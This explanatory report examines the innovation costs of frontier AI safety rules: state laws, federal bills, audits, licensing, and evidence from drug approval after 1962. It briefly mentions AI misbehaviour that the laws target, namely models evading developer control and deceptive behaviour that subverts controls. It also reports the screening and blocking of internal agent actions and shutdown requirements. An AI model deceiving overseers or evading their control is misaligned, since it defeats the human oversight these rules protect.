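# The Innovation Costs of Licensing and Safety Regulation for Frontier AI

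## What frontier AI rules require and what is claimed about their cost

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to regulate these companies because a model that helps with writing, coding and research may also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Most of the rules so far require documents, such as a published safety plan or a report when something goes wrong. Stricter proposals would require a developer to get government permission before releasing or even training a model. Critics say that such rules slow innovation. Supporters reply that well-aimed rules impose little burden and may even help. Both sides tend to argue about "regulation" in general, which is a poor way to settle the matter because publishing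 a document and waiting for a licence are very different burdens.

Laws usually identify a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that figure as one option and estimated that this much computation would cost roughly $100 million or more. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defines frontier models by their potential danger rather than their size, as models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Laws use compute as a proxy for danger because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

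A frontier developer usually reaches some of its users indirectly. It may run its own chatbot, but it also lets other companies send requests to the model from their software, or it publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can run and change it (an open-weight model). The companies that train the base model are upstream developers, and those that adapt it or build products on it are downstream developers. For example, a start-up that rents a model from another company and uses it to build a contract-reading tool for law firms is a downstream developer. The start-up can test its tool, but it usually cannot retrain the model and may know little about how the upstream developer trained it. Frontier rules place their duties on upstream developers, and much of the argument about the rules' cost is about how they affect downstream developers.

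### The ladder of rules

The lightest rule in use requires developers to publish a safety plan. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an example. The engrossed bill (the text that one chamber sends to the other, before final passage) requires a large frontier developer to describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it handles the risks of using the model inside the company. The developer must publish the plan, follow it and review it every year. It chooses its own danger thresholds, so the law enforces limits that the company set itself. Each new model also needs a transparency report, which can be the system card that developers commonly release with a model anyway.

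The plan has to cover only catastrophic risk. Illinois defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

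Incident reporting is a heavier duty because the developer does not choose when a report is due. The Illinois bill gives a developer 72 hours to report after it reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has happened, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws with the same deadline can still require quite different amounts of work, depending on which incidents count. In the Illinois bill's engrossed text, theft of a model's parameters counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that has not passed, also sets a 72-hour deadline but omits that condition, so developers would have to report any unauthorised access to the parameters.

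Illinois requires an independent audit, in which someone outside the company checks its account of itself. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. It sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor determines whether the company has substantially complied, so a company that faithfully followed a mediocre plan could pass.

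Enforceable standards address the quality of the safety plan itself. A regulator decides how much safety is enough and can act against a company that falls short. The FRONTIER Act would do this in part. An Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety plans, and the very largest developers would have to retain an outside verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It is unclear how a verifier would quantify either one. The penalties in this part of the bill, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to failures such as not hiring the verifier, not opening records to it or not responding to its report. A finding of inadequate precautions would bring publicity but would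 not by itself trigger these penalties. The verifier would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce only if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

A licence requires the developer to wait for the government's approval, whereas an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act lets the developer go ahead until the government finds a reason to stop it. A deployment licence applies to the release of a model, and Anderljung and colleagues compare it with drug regulation, where a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. A development licence applies to training. They compare it with the special certification that experimental aircraft need before test flights in the United States, and with the Federal Select Agent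 Program, which requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government and submit to inspections.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) gives several reasons why a deployment licence alone might not be enough. A thief could steal a model before its release. Developers use new models internally and test them with small groups, which blurs the line between development and deployment. They might also never sell some models, and instead sell intellectual property produced with them. The paper is still cautious about both development and deployment licences. It says licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and that it could be an excessive burden for the systems of 2023. Models have since become far more capable,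 which may or may not satisfy that condition. The size of a training run does not satisfy it, because the condition requires evidence of danger.

Higher rungs of this ladder tend to cost more, but a licence that an agency grants within a week could cost a developer less than an audit that occupies its senior safety staff for three months.

### The rules in December 2026

Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes binding laws in a few U.S. states, but only voluntary arrangements and bills that have not passed at the federal level. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to adopt the same core template. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one of the voluntary arrangements, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated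 Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large operators to keep the technical means to shut their systems down.

| Rule | Main duties | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | In force | January 2026 |
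| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Assess and disclose catastrophic risk, on much the same template as California | Enacted | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework; incident reports; annual independent audit | Enacted July 2026 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risk and report serious incidents | In force | Duties apply from August 2025 |
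| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls; external auditor; board committee | Voluntary | Signed September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Safety framework; incident reports; annual audit; outside assessment of the largest developers; emergency suspension orders | In House committees | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Shutdown capability; incident reports within 15 days; shutdown orders after an incident | In House committee | Introduced July 2026 |

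None of these seven requires a regulator's approval before a model is trained or released. Illinois comes close in form. Under the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, from January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. This resembles a licence, but the developer does not have to pass a safety test. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, and the statement it requires lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The licences mentioned throughout that bill are for outside verifiers.

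China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, can work much like a deployment licence. They require providers whose public services could sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures are administrative rules, not a statute, and whether a service is subject to these requirements depends on its public influence rather than its model's capability.

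The two federal bills may change, and they will lapse if Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November and that its sponsor was pressing for a vote before the session closes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author is rewriting it to widen incident reporting and add audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors, and that her Republican partner has not agreed to the changes.

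Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a more drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The September 2026 bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Until that agency opened, the pause would be more restrictive than any development licence, because developers would have nobody to ask for permission.

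### What the 2023 paper claims about innovation

Anderljung and colleagues briefly discuss the danger of "Reducing beneficial innovation" in their final section. They make four claims that call for different kinds of evidence.

It concedes that, other things being equal, any cost a government puts on developers slows innovation, and that every regulatory measure brings compliance costs, meaning money, staff time and computation that a firm would not otherwise have spent. The claim about compliance costs is hard to dispute, although the amount may be tiny where a rule requires something companies already do, such as publishing system cards. It is less certain that every such cost slows innovation. The form of a cost may matter more than its size. A modest annual fee gives a company with billions in revenue no obvious reason to train its next model later, but a required month's wait before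 each release causes a delay even if there is no fee.

The paper then argues that this cost should be weighed against two effects of leaving development unregulated. The first is the harm it may do, which falls largely on the public and would count even if it had no effect on innovation. The second is lost innovation, because companies hold back when they do not know what the law will be, or because an accident sets off a public backlash that shuts out useful products along with dangerous ones. If this is right, an industry without rules would not develop at full speed, and a study that counted only compliance costs would overstate how much innovation a rule takes away. The argument also counts against some regulation, since a vague rule, or one that legislators keep rewriting, creates uncertainty too.

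The authors also "tentatively believe" that their proposals can support beneficial innovation, both by covering only a targeted subset of AI systems and by dealing with problems upstream, so that smaller companies can build applications with confidence. They give no figures and cite no studies in this passage, and a note on the first page says that not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

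These two claims are distinct and in slight tension. A narrow target limits who has a duty but not who is affected, because the few companies under the rule are the ones whose models others rent. If a safety review delays a frontier model by two months, the start-up with the contract-reading tool has no form to fill in but still waits two months for the better model. The upstream claim holds only if the rule gives the start-up information or assurance that it would otherwise have had to buy or do without. A law about catastrophes may offer little of that to a firm whose main worry is that the model will misread a clause.

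Politicians have since made similar claims with less hedging. When Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, his office quoted him as saying that it focuses on the largest developers and gives them "clear rules of the road". In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a supporter of the Kill Switch Act went further and predicted that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers that their competitors cannot. Neither statement includes a measurement. If a shutdown capability does speed up shipping and win customers, companies would have a reason to build it without a law. A law may still be needed if customers cannot tell from outside which developers have the capability, but that argument would need evidence from actual buyers.

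The 2023 paper is more candid about what could go wrong. It warns that rules could become hard to change before anyone understands the technology, that regulators might keep widening the definition of a dangerous capability, and that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences. It also warns of regulatory capture, where firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Several of the people who wrote it worked at companies that would be first in line for a licence, which is a reason for some scepticism, though it hardly counts against the warning about concentration.

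### Three meanings of innovation

Whether a rule "slows innovation" also depends on what counts as innovation. People in this debate use the word for more capable models, for research that makes models safer, and for new applications of existing models. A rule can slow the development of more capable models and help new applications, or the reverse.

A development licence would most directly affect more capable models, as some of its supporters intend. Anderljung and colleagues suggest, among other standards for frontier models, avoiding large jumps in capability between generations, perhaps by limiting each new model to a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe. A company under such a standard might train a smaller model than it could have, which would be an intended effect of the rule. Whether society loses anything depends on how useful and how dangerous the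 larger model would have been.

Almost nobody wants less safety research. A particular concern in the paper is that regulation might burden work on reliability and safety, and so worsen the problem it was meant to solve. This could happen if the specialists who test a model for dangerous capabilities also have to write the reports and meet with the auditors. Regulation could equally create a market for better tests. The effect depends partly on how the rules are drafted. Both the engrossed Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act exclude sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation from their definition of deployment, so such sharing does not trigger the duties that come with a release. However, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could halt internal use of a model, including safety experiments, unless the Secretary of Commerce exempted them.

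New applications depend on access to models, whether those models are old or new. A deployment licence would hold back the newest model and everything downstream firms might build on it, but those firms could still build on its predecessor. A shutdown order, by contrast, can remove a model that products already run on. The AI Kill Switch Act makes some provision for this. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider graduated measures, including a move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and it requires a company under an order to notify its users as far as practicable. A hospital might buy an AI tool more readily if it knew that someone could switch the model off, but the start-up selling the tool would want to know how much notice it would get.

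## What compliance costs a frontier developer

A safety rule for frontier AI usually costs a developer less than the price of everything it requires, because the largest developers already do much of the work. Suppose a new law requires tests for dangerous capabilities that cost a company $10 million a year. If the company would have spent $9 million on them anyway, the law has a gross cost of $10 million and an added cost of $1 million. The added cost is the one that matters for innovation, but it is harder to measure because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the law. Some voluntary safety work may be meant to prevent regulation or prepare for it, and a company could drop that work in a bad year if no law required it.

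### What each duty consumes

A safety plan mostly takes staff time. California requires much the same plan as Illinois, and a large developer in California must update it within 30 days of any material change (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). A company that already publishes such a plan has most of the text. But the law adds civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so lawyers will want to check each sentence about testing, and someone has to confirm that the engineers are doing what the plan says.

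Capability tests require specialists and computation. Testers have to write tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, run the model on them many times, because it may fail once and succeed on the next attempt, and find experts who can judge the answers. Computation costs rise when the model works for hours on a single task. California lets developers choose their tests, so a company satisfied with its current testing may have little to add. A stricter regime could be much more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one in which regulators who doubted a model's safety could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training before its release. Each round would require more specialist time and computation.

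An outside audit may cost a developer more in staff time and security than in fees. Staff have to find documents, explain them and answer questions, and a deeper audit needs access to the company's systems. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It will presumably have to vet these people, control what they can copy and accept some risk of a leak. No law required Anthropic to offer this, and the companies that signed the White House accord have also promised independent auditors. If they keep that promise, the annual audit in Illinois may add little beyond a second report in a different format, but the same audit will add more to their costs if the accord lapses and they stop using auditors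 voluntarily.

Incident reporting costs little for a company that already monitors its models, at least until something goes wrong. California allows 15 days for most reports, compared with 72 hours in Illinois. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026, says that Anthropic screens every action AI agents take on its main internal platform. It made more than a billion screening decisions in August and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 actions. Probably very few of them, if any, came near the legal definition of a critical incident. But California's definition includes deceptive behaviour by a model that subverts its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, so a developer needs a procedure for spotting any action that might qualify. Compliance therefore adds the work of sorting blocked actions, keeping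 people on call to do it, and making a legal judgment by a deadline.

Security for model weights (the trained parameters) could become the most expensive duty, although current state laws require developers to do little more than describe it. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research institute. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop organised cybercriminals or its own disloyal employees. He thinks that companies aiming for the top levels, which are meant to withstand attacks by states, may need help from intelligence agencies. A law that required those levels could mean guarded buildings, background checks and slower access for researchers who work with the weights every day. Developers have an obvious reason to protect an asset worth billions of dollars, but less reason to pay for protection against harm that a thief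 might do to other people.

### The published estimates

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring companies with advanced models or large computing clusters to report to it every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examines the bureau's estimate of the burden. The bureau expected the reporting survey to take 5,000 hours a year in total and estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to answer it. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend 333 hours, or about two months of one person's time. If only five had to report and the total stayed the same, each would spend 1,000 hours.

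This estimate covers the time needed to answer a survey, but not the cost of any safety tests whose results a company might report. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the bureau that even the survey would take much longer. The chief executive of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year, but her firm is not a frontier developer and Rinehart does not report how she reached the figure.

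Official estimates of this kind warrant skepticism. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office examined 200 estimates of paperwork burden and found that 76 never converted hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often rely on an analyst's personal judgment and seldom check the result against experience.

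As an alternative, Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed to comply. He later applied the method to New York's RAISE Act, and reports the results in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025). The table compares his figures for the two frontier rules with those for two California privacy rules.

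| Rule | Companies covered | Official hours per company, first year | Language models' hours, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reporting rule (proposed) | Up to 15 | 333 | 280 to 1,140 |
| RAISE Act (version of June 2025) | Frontier developers | Not compared | 1,070 to 2,810 |
| California privacy risk assessments | Up to 52,326 | 120 | 90 to 580 |
| California automated-decision rules | Up to 52,326 | 240 to 360 | 80 to 730 |

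Rinehart concludes that official figures are systematically too low. The results for the Commerce Department's rule only weakly support this. ChatGPT's estimate was below the official one, Grok's was slightly above it at 380 hours, and only Claude's was much higher. The gap is clearer in the later years of the privacy rules. California expected risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours a year after the first year, while Claude and Grok estimated 150 to 240.

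It is hard to know how much weight to give the language models' estimates. They aren't based on experience of compliance work, and they depend on which tasks each model includes. They also aren't fully independent, since developers train the models on much of the same text. In a later exercise, Rinehart noticed that Grok listed a set of wages and then used an hourly rate that did not follow from them. He treats the method as a rough check, which seems right. The estimates can give reason to suspect that an official figure has missed something, but they can't establish the true cost.

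For frontier developers, though, even large errors in these numbers make little difference. The highest estimate for the RAISE Act, 2,810 hours, is about one and a third full-time jobs. That would cost about $700,000 at $250 an hour, the top of the range in the Google Gemini estimate for a mix of legal and technical staff. Specialists at frontier companies may cost far more, but even at $1,000 an hour the total is $2.8 million. The models' estimates for later years are lower, between 280 and 1,600 hours. If the Commerce Department's figure were ten times too low, the cost at $250 an hour would be about $830,000 per company, close to the top of the Pundi X range.

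### Much larger figures from much broader rules

Most of the billion-dollar costs often quoted in debates about AI regulation are for rules on software that makes automated decisions, such as screening job applicants or setting insurance prices. California's official analysis put the first-year cost of its automated-decision rules at $835 million. Rinehart calculates that the cost over ten years could reach $210 billion if every covered business complied and hired outside programmers at market rates, though he calls this his most extreme case and prefers a lower estimate.

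The totals are large because the rules cover so many businesses. The official first-year cost for one business was $21,874 to $32,810, less than a frontier developer would pay under most of the estimates above. If a frontier rule led 15 developers to spend $20 million a year each on compliance, the total would be $300 million, less than California's $835 million, but each developer would pay hundreds of times as much as a typical business under the privacy rules.

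Cost estimates for California's AB 1018, another bill on automated decisions, have the same problem. In Rinehart's analysis, most estimates from four language models fell between $2 million and $6 million per company over ten years, with extremes of $620,000 and $8.3 million. Some of his totals for the whole economy run into the trillions, but he warns that they are sure to be too high because he had to match the affected companies to very broad industry categories. The bill would reach banks, hospitals, landlords and public agencies. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year afterwards. These costs are serious and may be a good argument against AB 1018, but they are almost no guide to the costs of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which apply to companies that train frontier models and do not regulate a hospital's scheduling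 software.

### Compliance beside the rest of the budget

Frontier developers spend most of their money on computation. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025. That included $4.1 billion on computation for training and research and $2.7 billion on running models for users. The remaining $2.9 billion includes staff costs, which Epoch could not separate from other spending. The estimate is approximate because it relies on press reports of the company's projections from December 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi, 2026) cites the company's later registration statement for its share sale, which gives a similar figure for spending on computing capacity, $7.3 billion, and revenue of $4.6 billion for the year.

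Budgets have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It also reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as the year before. If a law's requirements had stayed the same, the cost of complying with it would have become a much smaller share of either company's budget.

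An illustrative compliance budget of $20 million a year could pay for 30 specialists at $400,000 each, $3 million of audit fees and $5 million of computation. This figure is deliberately high, about seven times the highest RAISE Act estimate when priced at $1,000 an hour.

| $20 million a year compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of a developer earning $500 million | $500 million | 4% |
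| Revenue of a developer earning $40 billion | $40 billion | 0.05% |
| Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 | $9.7 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's training and research computation in 2025 | $4.1 billion | 0.5% |
| Safety's part of that computation, if 6% | $246 million | 8% |

The first row describes a company right at the revenue threshold for California's fuller duties, where a fixed cost is largest relative to revenue. The second resembles Anthropic, whose revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 thezvi puts at $35 billion. Revenue can be a misleading measure for firms that lose money. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that expenses were two to three times revenue at the three AI companies it examined, so a cost equal to 4% of revenue might be 1.3% to 2% of such a firm's spending.

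The last row uses a less reliable number. Soni reports that about 6% of the computation Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July 2026, and the table applies that share to the 2025 budget. The company called the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Still, the row shows that an expense too small to notice in the company's accounts could be a substantial part of its safety budget.

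Belfield argues that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs. A large training run already involves extensive planning and risk assessment, he says, so sharing that assessment with a government would add little. He gives no figures, but the estimates above support him on the cost of documents. His argument is less convincing for the regime he proposes, in which regulators could refuse to approve a training run, because losing permission to use thousands of chips it has already paid for would cost a company much more than sending a document to an agency.

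### When a small share has a large effect

Even a cost of 0.05% of revenue can matter, because a company often can't quickly buy more of what a rule uses up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic describing its computing capacity as a single pool divided among research, model development, customers and internal use. The company also says that demand has historically exceeded that capacity. A required test may therefore displace a training experiment or paid work for a customer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, infers that Anthropic sells customers less computation than they would buy because it values the research more. If he is right, the price of the chips understates what the company gives up when it uses them for tests.

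Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the effect. It follows a company through an 18-month period of rapid progress, starting with half of its computation in capability research. If the company moves one percentage point of its total computation from that research to safety, research loses a fiftieth of its computation. Gan assumes that progress depends on the square root of computation, so the pace falls by only about 1%. On its own, that would add about 0.18 months to the period. But the company's stock of chips keeps growing, so it makes up the lost work faster at the end, and the delay is 0.11 months, or roughly three days.

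On that basis, $20 million of extra testing would delay capability research by less than a day over 18 months, because it is about 0.27% of the $7.3 billion that Anthropic spent on computing capacity in 2025. Moving five percentage points of computing capacity away from capability research would delay it by a little over half a month. If the company took the capacity from customers instead, capability research would not slow, but customers would get less service. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how research responds to computation, which he chose for a scenario and did not measure. With a different assumption about that response, his estimate for one percentage point falls to 0.08 months.

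Staff may be a tighter constraint than chips. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi, but only some of them can judge whether a model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon. Suppose 40 people can do this and an audit takes a tenth of their time. The company would lose the equivalent of four employees, less than 0.1% of its workforce, but also a tenth of its capacity for the work the law is meant to encourage. Hiring replacements takes time, and auditors and government agencies may be trying to hire the same people.

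A company can limit this diversion by employing compliance staff to write the reports and bringing in the specialists only for questions that need them. Time spent on an audit can also be useful research if the auditor finds a weakness in a test that its designers had missed. AI may ease the shortage as well. In the week that Anthropic sampled, safety took 12% of the computation used for research carried out by AI, twice the overall share, but that figure doesn't show whether the work replaced any human effort. To find out whether audits crowd out safety research, someone would need to record how safety teams spend their hours before and after a law takes effect.

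A requirement to withhold a model can cost a developer much more. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was about $183 million a day. If withholding a new model reduced that by a tenth, the company would lose $20 million in just over a day, although it might recover some of the money after the release. Even a law that mainly requires documents can force a developer to withhold a model. Illinois requires developers to follow their published plans, so a company that has promised not to release a dangerous model without certain safeguards could break the law by releasing it before they are in place.

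The cost of the law also depends on what the company would have done without it. Gan notes that Anthropic says it has already delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that its safety measures could keep pace. A law requiring the same caution would have added no cost on those occasions, but it would impose one on a company that wanted to release its model sooner.

Some required tests may save a developer money. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's registration statement that dangerous abilities may be discovered only after release, and that the company might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense". A test that finds such an ability before release could spare the company part of that expense, and a full account of compliance costs would have to subtract that saving.

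## What waiting for approval costs

Even if a licence has a small fee and requires little paperwork, waiting for it can cost more than everything else in the compliance budget. Medicine has long had approval requirements, so much of the evidence about their costs comes from drugs and medical devices.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term "approval regulation" for rules under which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides whether new medicines can go on sale. A rule that requires tests but gives the regulator no veto is closer to the audits and reports that American states now require.

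Every stage of approval takes time. The developer assembles a submission, and the regulator's staff review it. They may ask for more tests, which the developer has to run and write up before the review can continue. Then someone has to decide, perhaps after consulting outside advisers. Submissions can also get longer over the years. *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*, a 1977 account by the political scientist Seidman, relays figures from the drug company Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes for an anaesthetic in 1968.

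A deadline can limit the wait. American drug applications once took effect automatically unless the FDA rejected them within a set period. Congress removed that limit in 1962, which let the FDA take as long as it thought necessary. But an agency that runs out of time under a deadline may approve something it has not understood or reject it to be safe.

### The two errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a safe one. A stricter standard makes the first error rarer but the second more common, and only better tests reduce both.

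The second mistake, holding back a good drug, is much harder to see. The patients who would have recovered usually never learn that the drug existed, whereas the victims of a harmful drug can be identified and their families can testify. Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who said that Congress had held more hearings criticising approvals than the agency could count, but that the agency could not find a single hearing into a failure to approve a drug. This pattern gives officials good reason to ask for another test before approving a drug.

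Requiring approval can cause a long delay that nobody planned. FDA staff told Seidman that one official who could block heart drugs distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. An AI licensing office would probably also depend on a few specialists, at least at first, and one of them could have the same power.

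The imbalance might be smaller for frontier AI. A developer with a finished model would complain loudly, and its customers could see what rivals were selling abroad. But the products that downstream firms would have built on the model would be as invisible as the untreated patients. Harm from a model that the regulator wrongly approved might also be hard to trace, for example if a criminal used it to plan a cyberattack and left no record of it.

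### An illustrative three-month review

Suppose a new model would create $1 billion of value a month for its users and developer combined. A review that delays its release by three months would then cost $3 billion, which is 150 times the $20 million annual compliance budget. Both the monthly value and the compliance budget are invented for illustration.

The calculation assumes that the review starts only after the developer finishes its own tests. If those tests take two months and the regulator reviews the results as they arrive, a three-month review adds only one month of delay. The table shows how the cost changes with this and other assumptions.

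| Illustrative case | Added delay | Cost of delay | Multiple of a $20 million compliance bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month review begins after the developer's tests | 3 months | $3 billion | 150 |
| Review begins alongside two months of tests | 1 month | $1 billion | 50 |
| Same, but the regulator's request for more tests adds six weeks | 2.5 months | $2.5 billion | 125 |
| Review begins alongside tests; users keep an older model worth $800 million a month | 1 month | $200 million | 10 |
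| Review finishes before the developer's tests do | None | None | 0 |

While a new model awaits approval, users can usually keep using an older one, so they lose the difference between the two. That difference may be small for someone drafting emails and very large for a laboratory whose research the older model cannot do.

Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators see clinical trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the firm. They also argue that the main cost of approval regulation is the required experiments, not the agency's decision. If so, a fast decision saves little when the tests before it are long, and a licence based on tests that the developer would run anyway could be fairly cheap. But reviewing tests as they happen is harder when the product keeps changing. A developer may retrain a model in the last weeks of development to fix a problem, and the regulator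 then has to decide whether the earlier results still apply.

### What happened to drugs after 1962

The best-known estimate of what approval costs comes from a change in American drug law. Since 1938, companies had needed to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required proof that it worked, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people. The change followed the discovery that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects.

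Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a single active formula that nobody has marketed before. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments, he modeled drug development as a response to growing sales of prescriptions and doctors' services. He fitted the model to 15 years of data ending in 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

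Having fewer drugs would not hurt consumers if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman checked whether the law had kept out ineffective drugs in particular. He used sales data and the opinions of hospitals, state health programmes and the American Medical Association. He concluded that it had not, and that the law's net effect on consumers was like a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases. In Seidman's summary, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition.

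One of Peltzman's own comparisons fits that conclusion less well. He used the medical association's evaluations to count drugs that seemed ineffective, or no better than something cheaper. They fell from 16 of 80 drugs (20%) in 1960 to 1962 to nine of 94 (just under 10%) in 1964 to 1970. Peltzman gave this little weight because the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance and because the money wasted on such drugs was small in both periods. The first reason is weaker than the second, since a result that just misses significance in a sample of 174 drugs is not good evidence that nothing changed.

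Critics have mostly attacked the forecast. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that Peltzman attributed everything his model could not explain to regulation. Other things changed at about the same time. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made doctors slower to prescribe new drugs and companies slower to sell them, whatever the law required. Advances in drug safety science may have led companies to run more expensive tests for their own protection. Peltzman's model included demand for drugs but none of these influences on supply.

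The FDA instead replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady. Grabowski and colleagues doubt this, since most academic lists of important drugs also show a decline. New drugs' share of prescription drug sales also fell. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20% of sales at the end of that period, but those introduced from 1967 to 1971 made up only 5.5%.

Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971, so comparing the two countries partly tests whether the 1962 law caused the American decline in new drugs. Peltzman cites data showing that American introductions were 1.13 times the British number in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times from 1966 to 1971. A worldwide shortage of discoveries alone should not have cut the ratio by half. However, new drugs became rarer in Britain too. Grabowski and colleagues explain that this could reflect such a shortage,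 or American rules that discouraged companies from developing drugs they had hoped to sell in both countries. The 1962 law probably reduced the number of new drugs substantially, but Peltzman's claim that it caused the entire decline is too strong.

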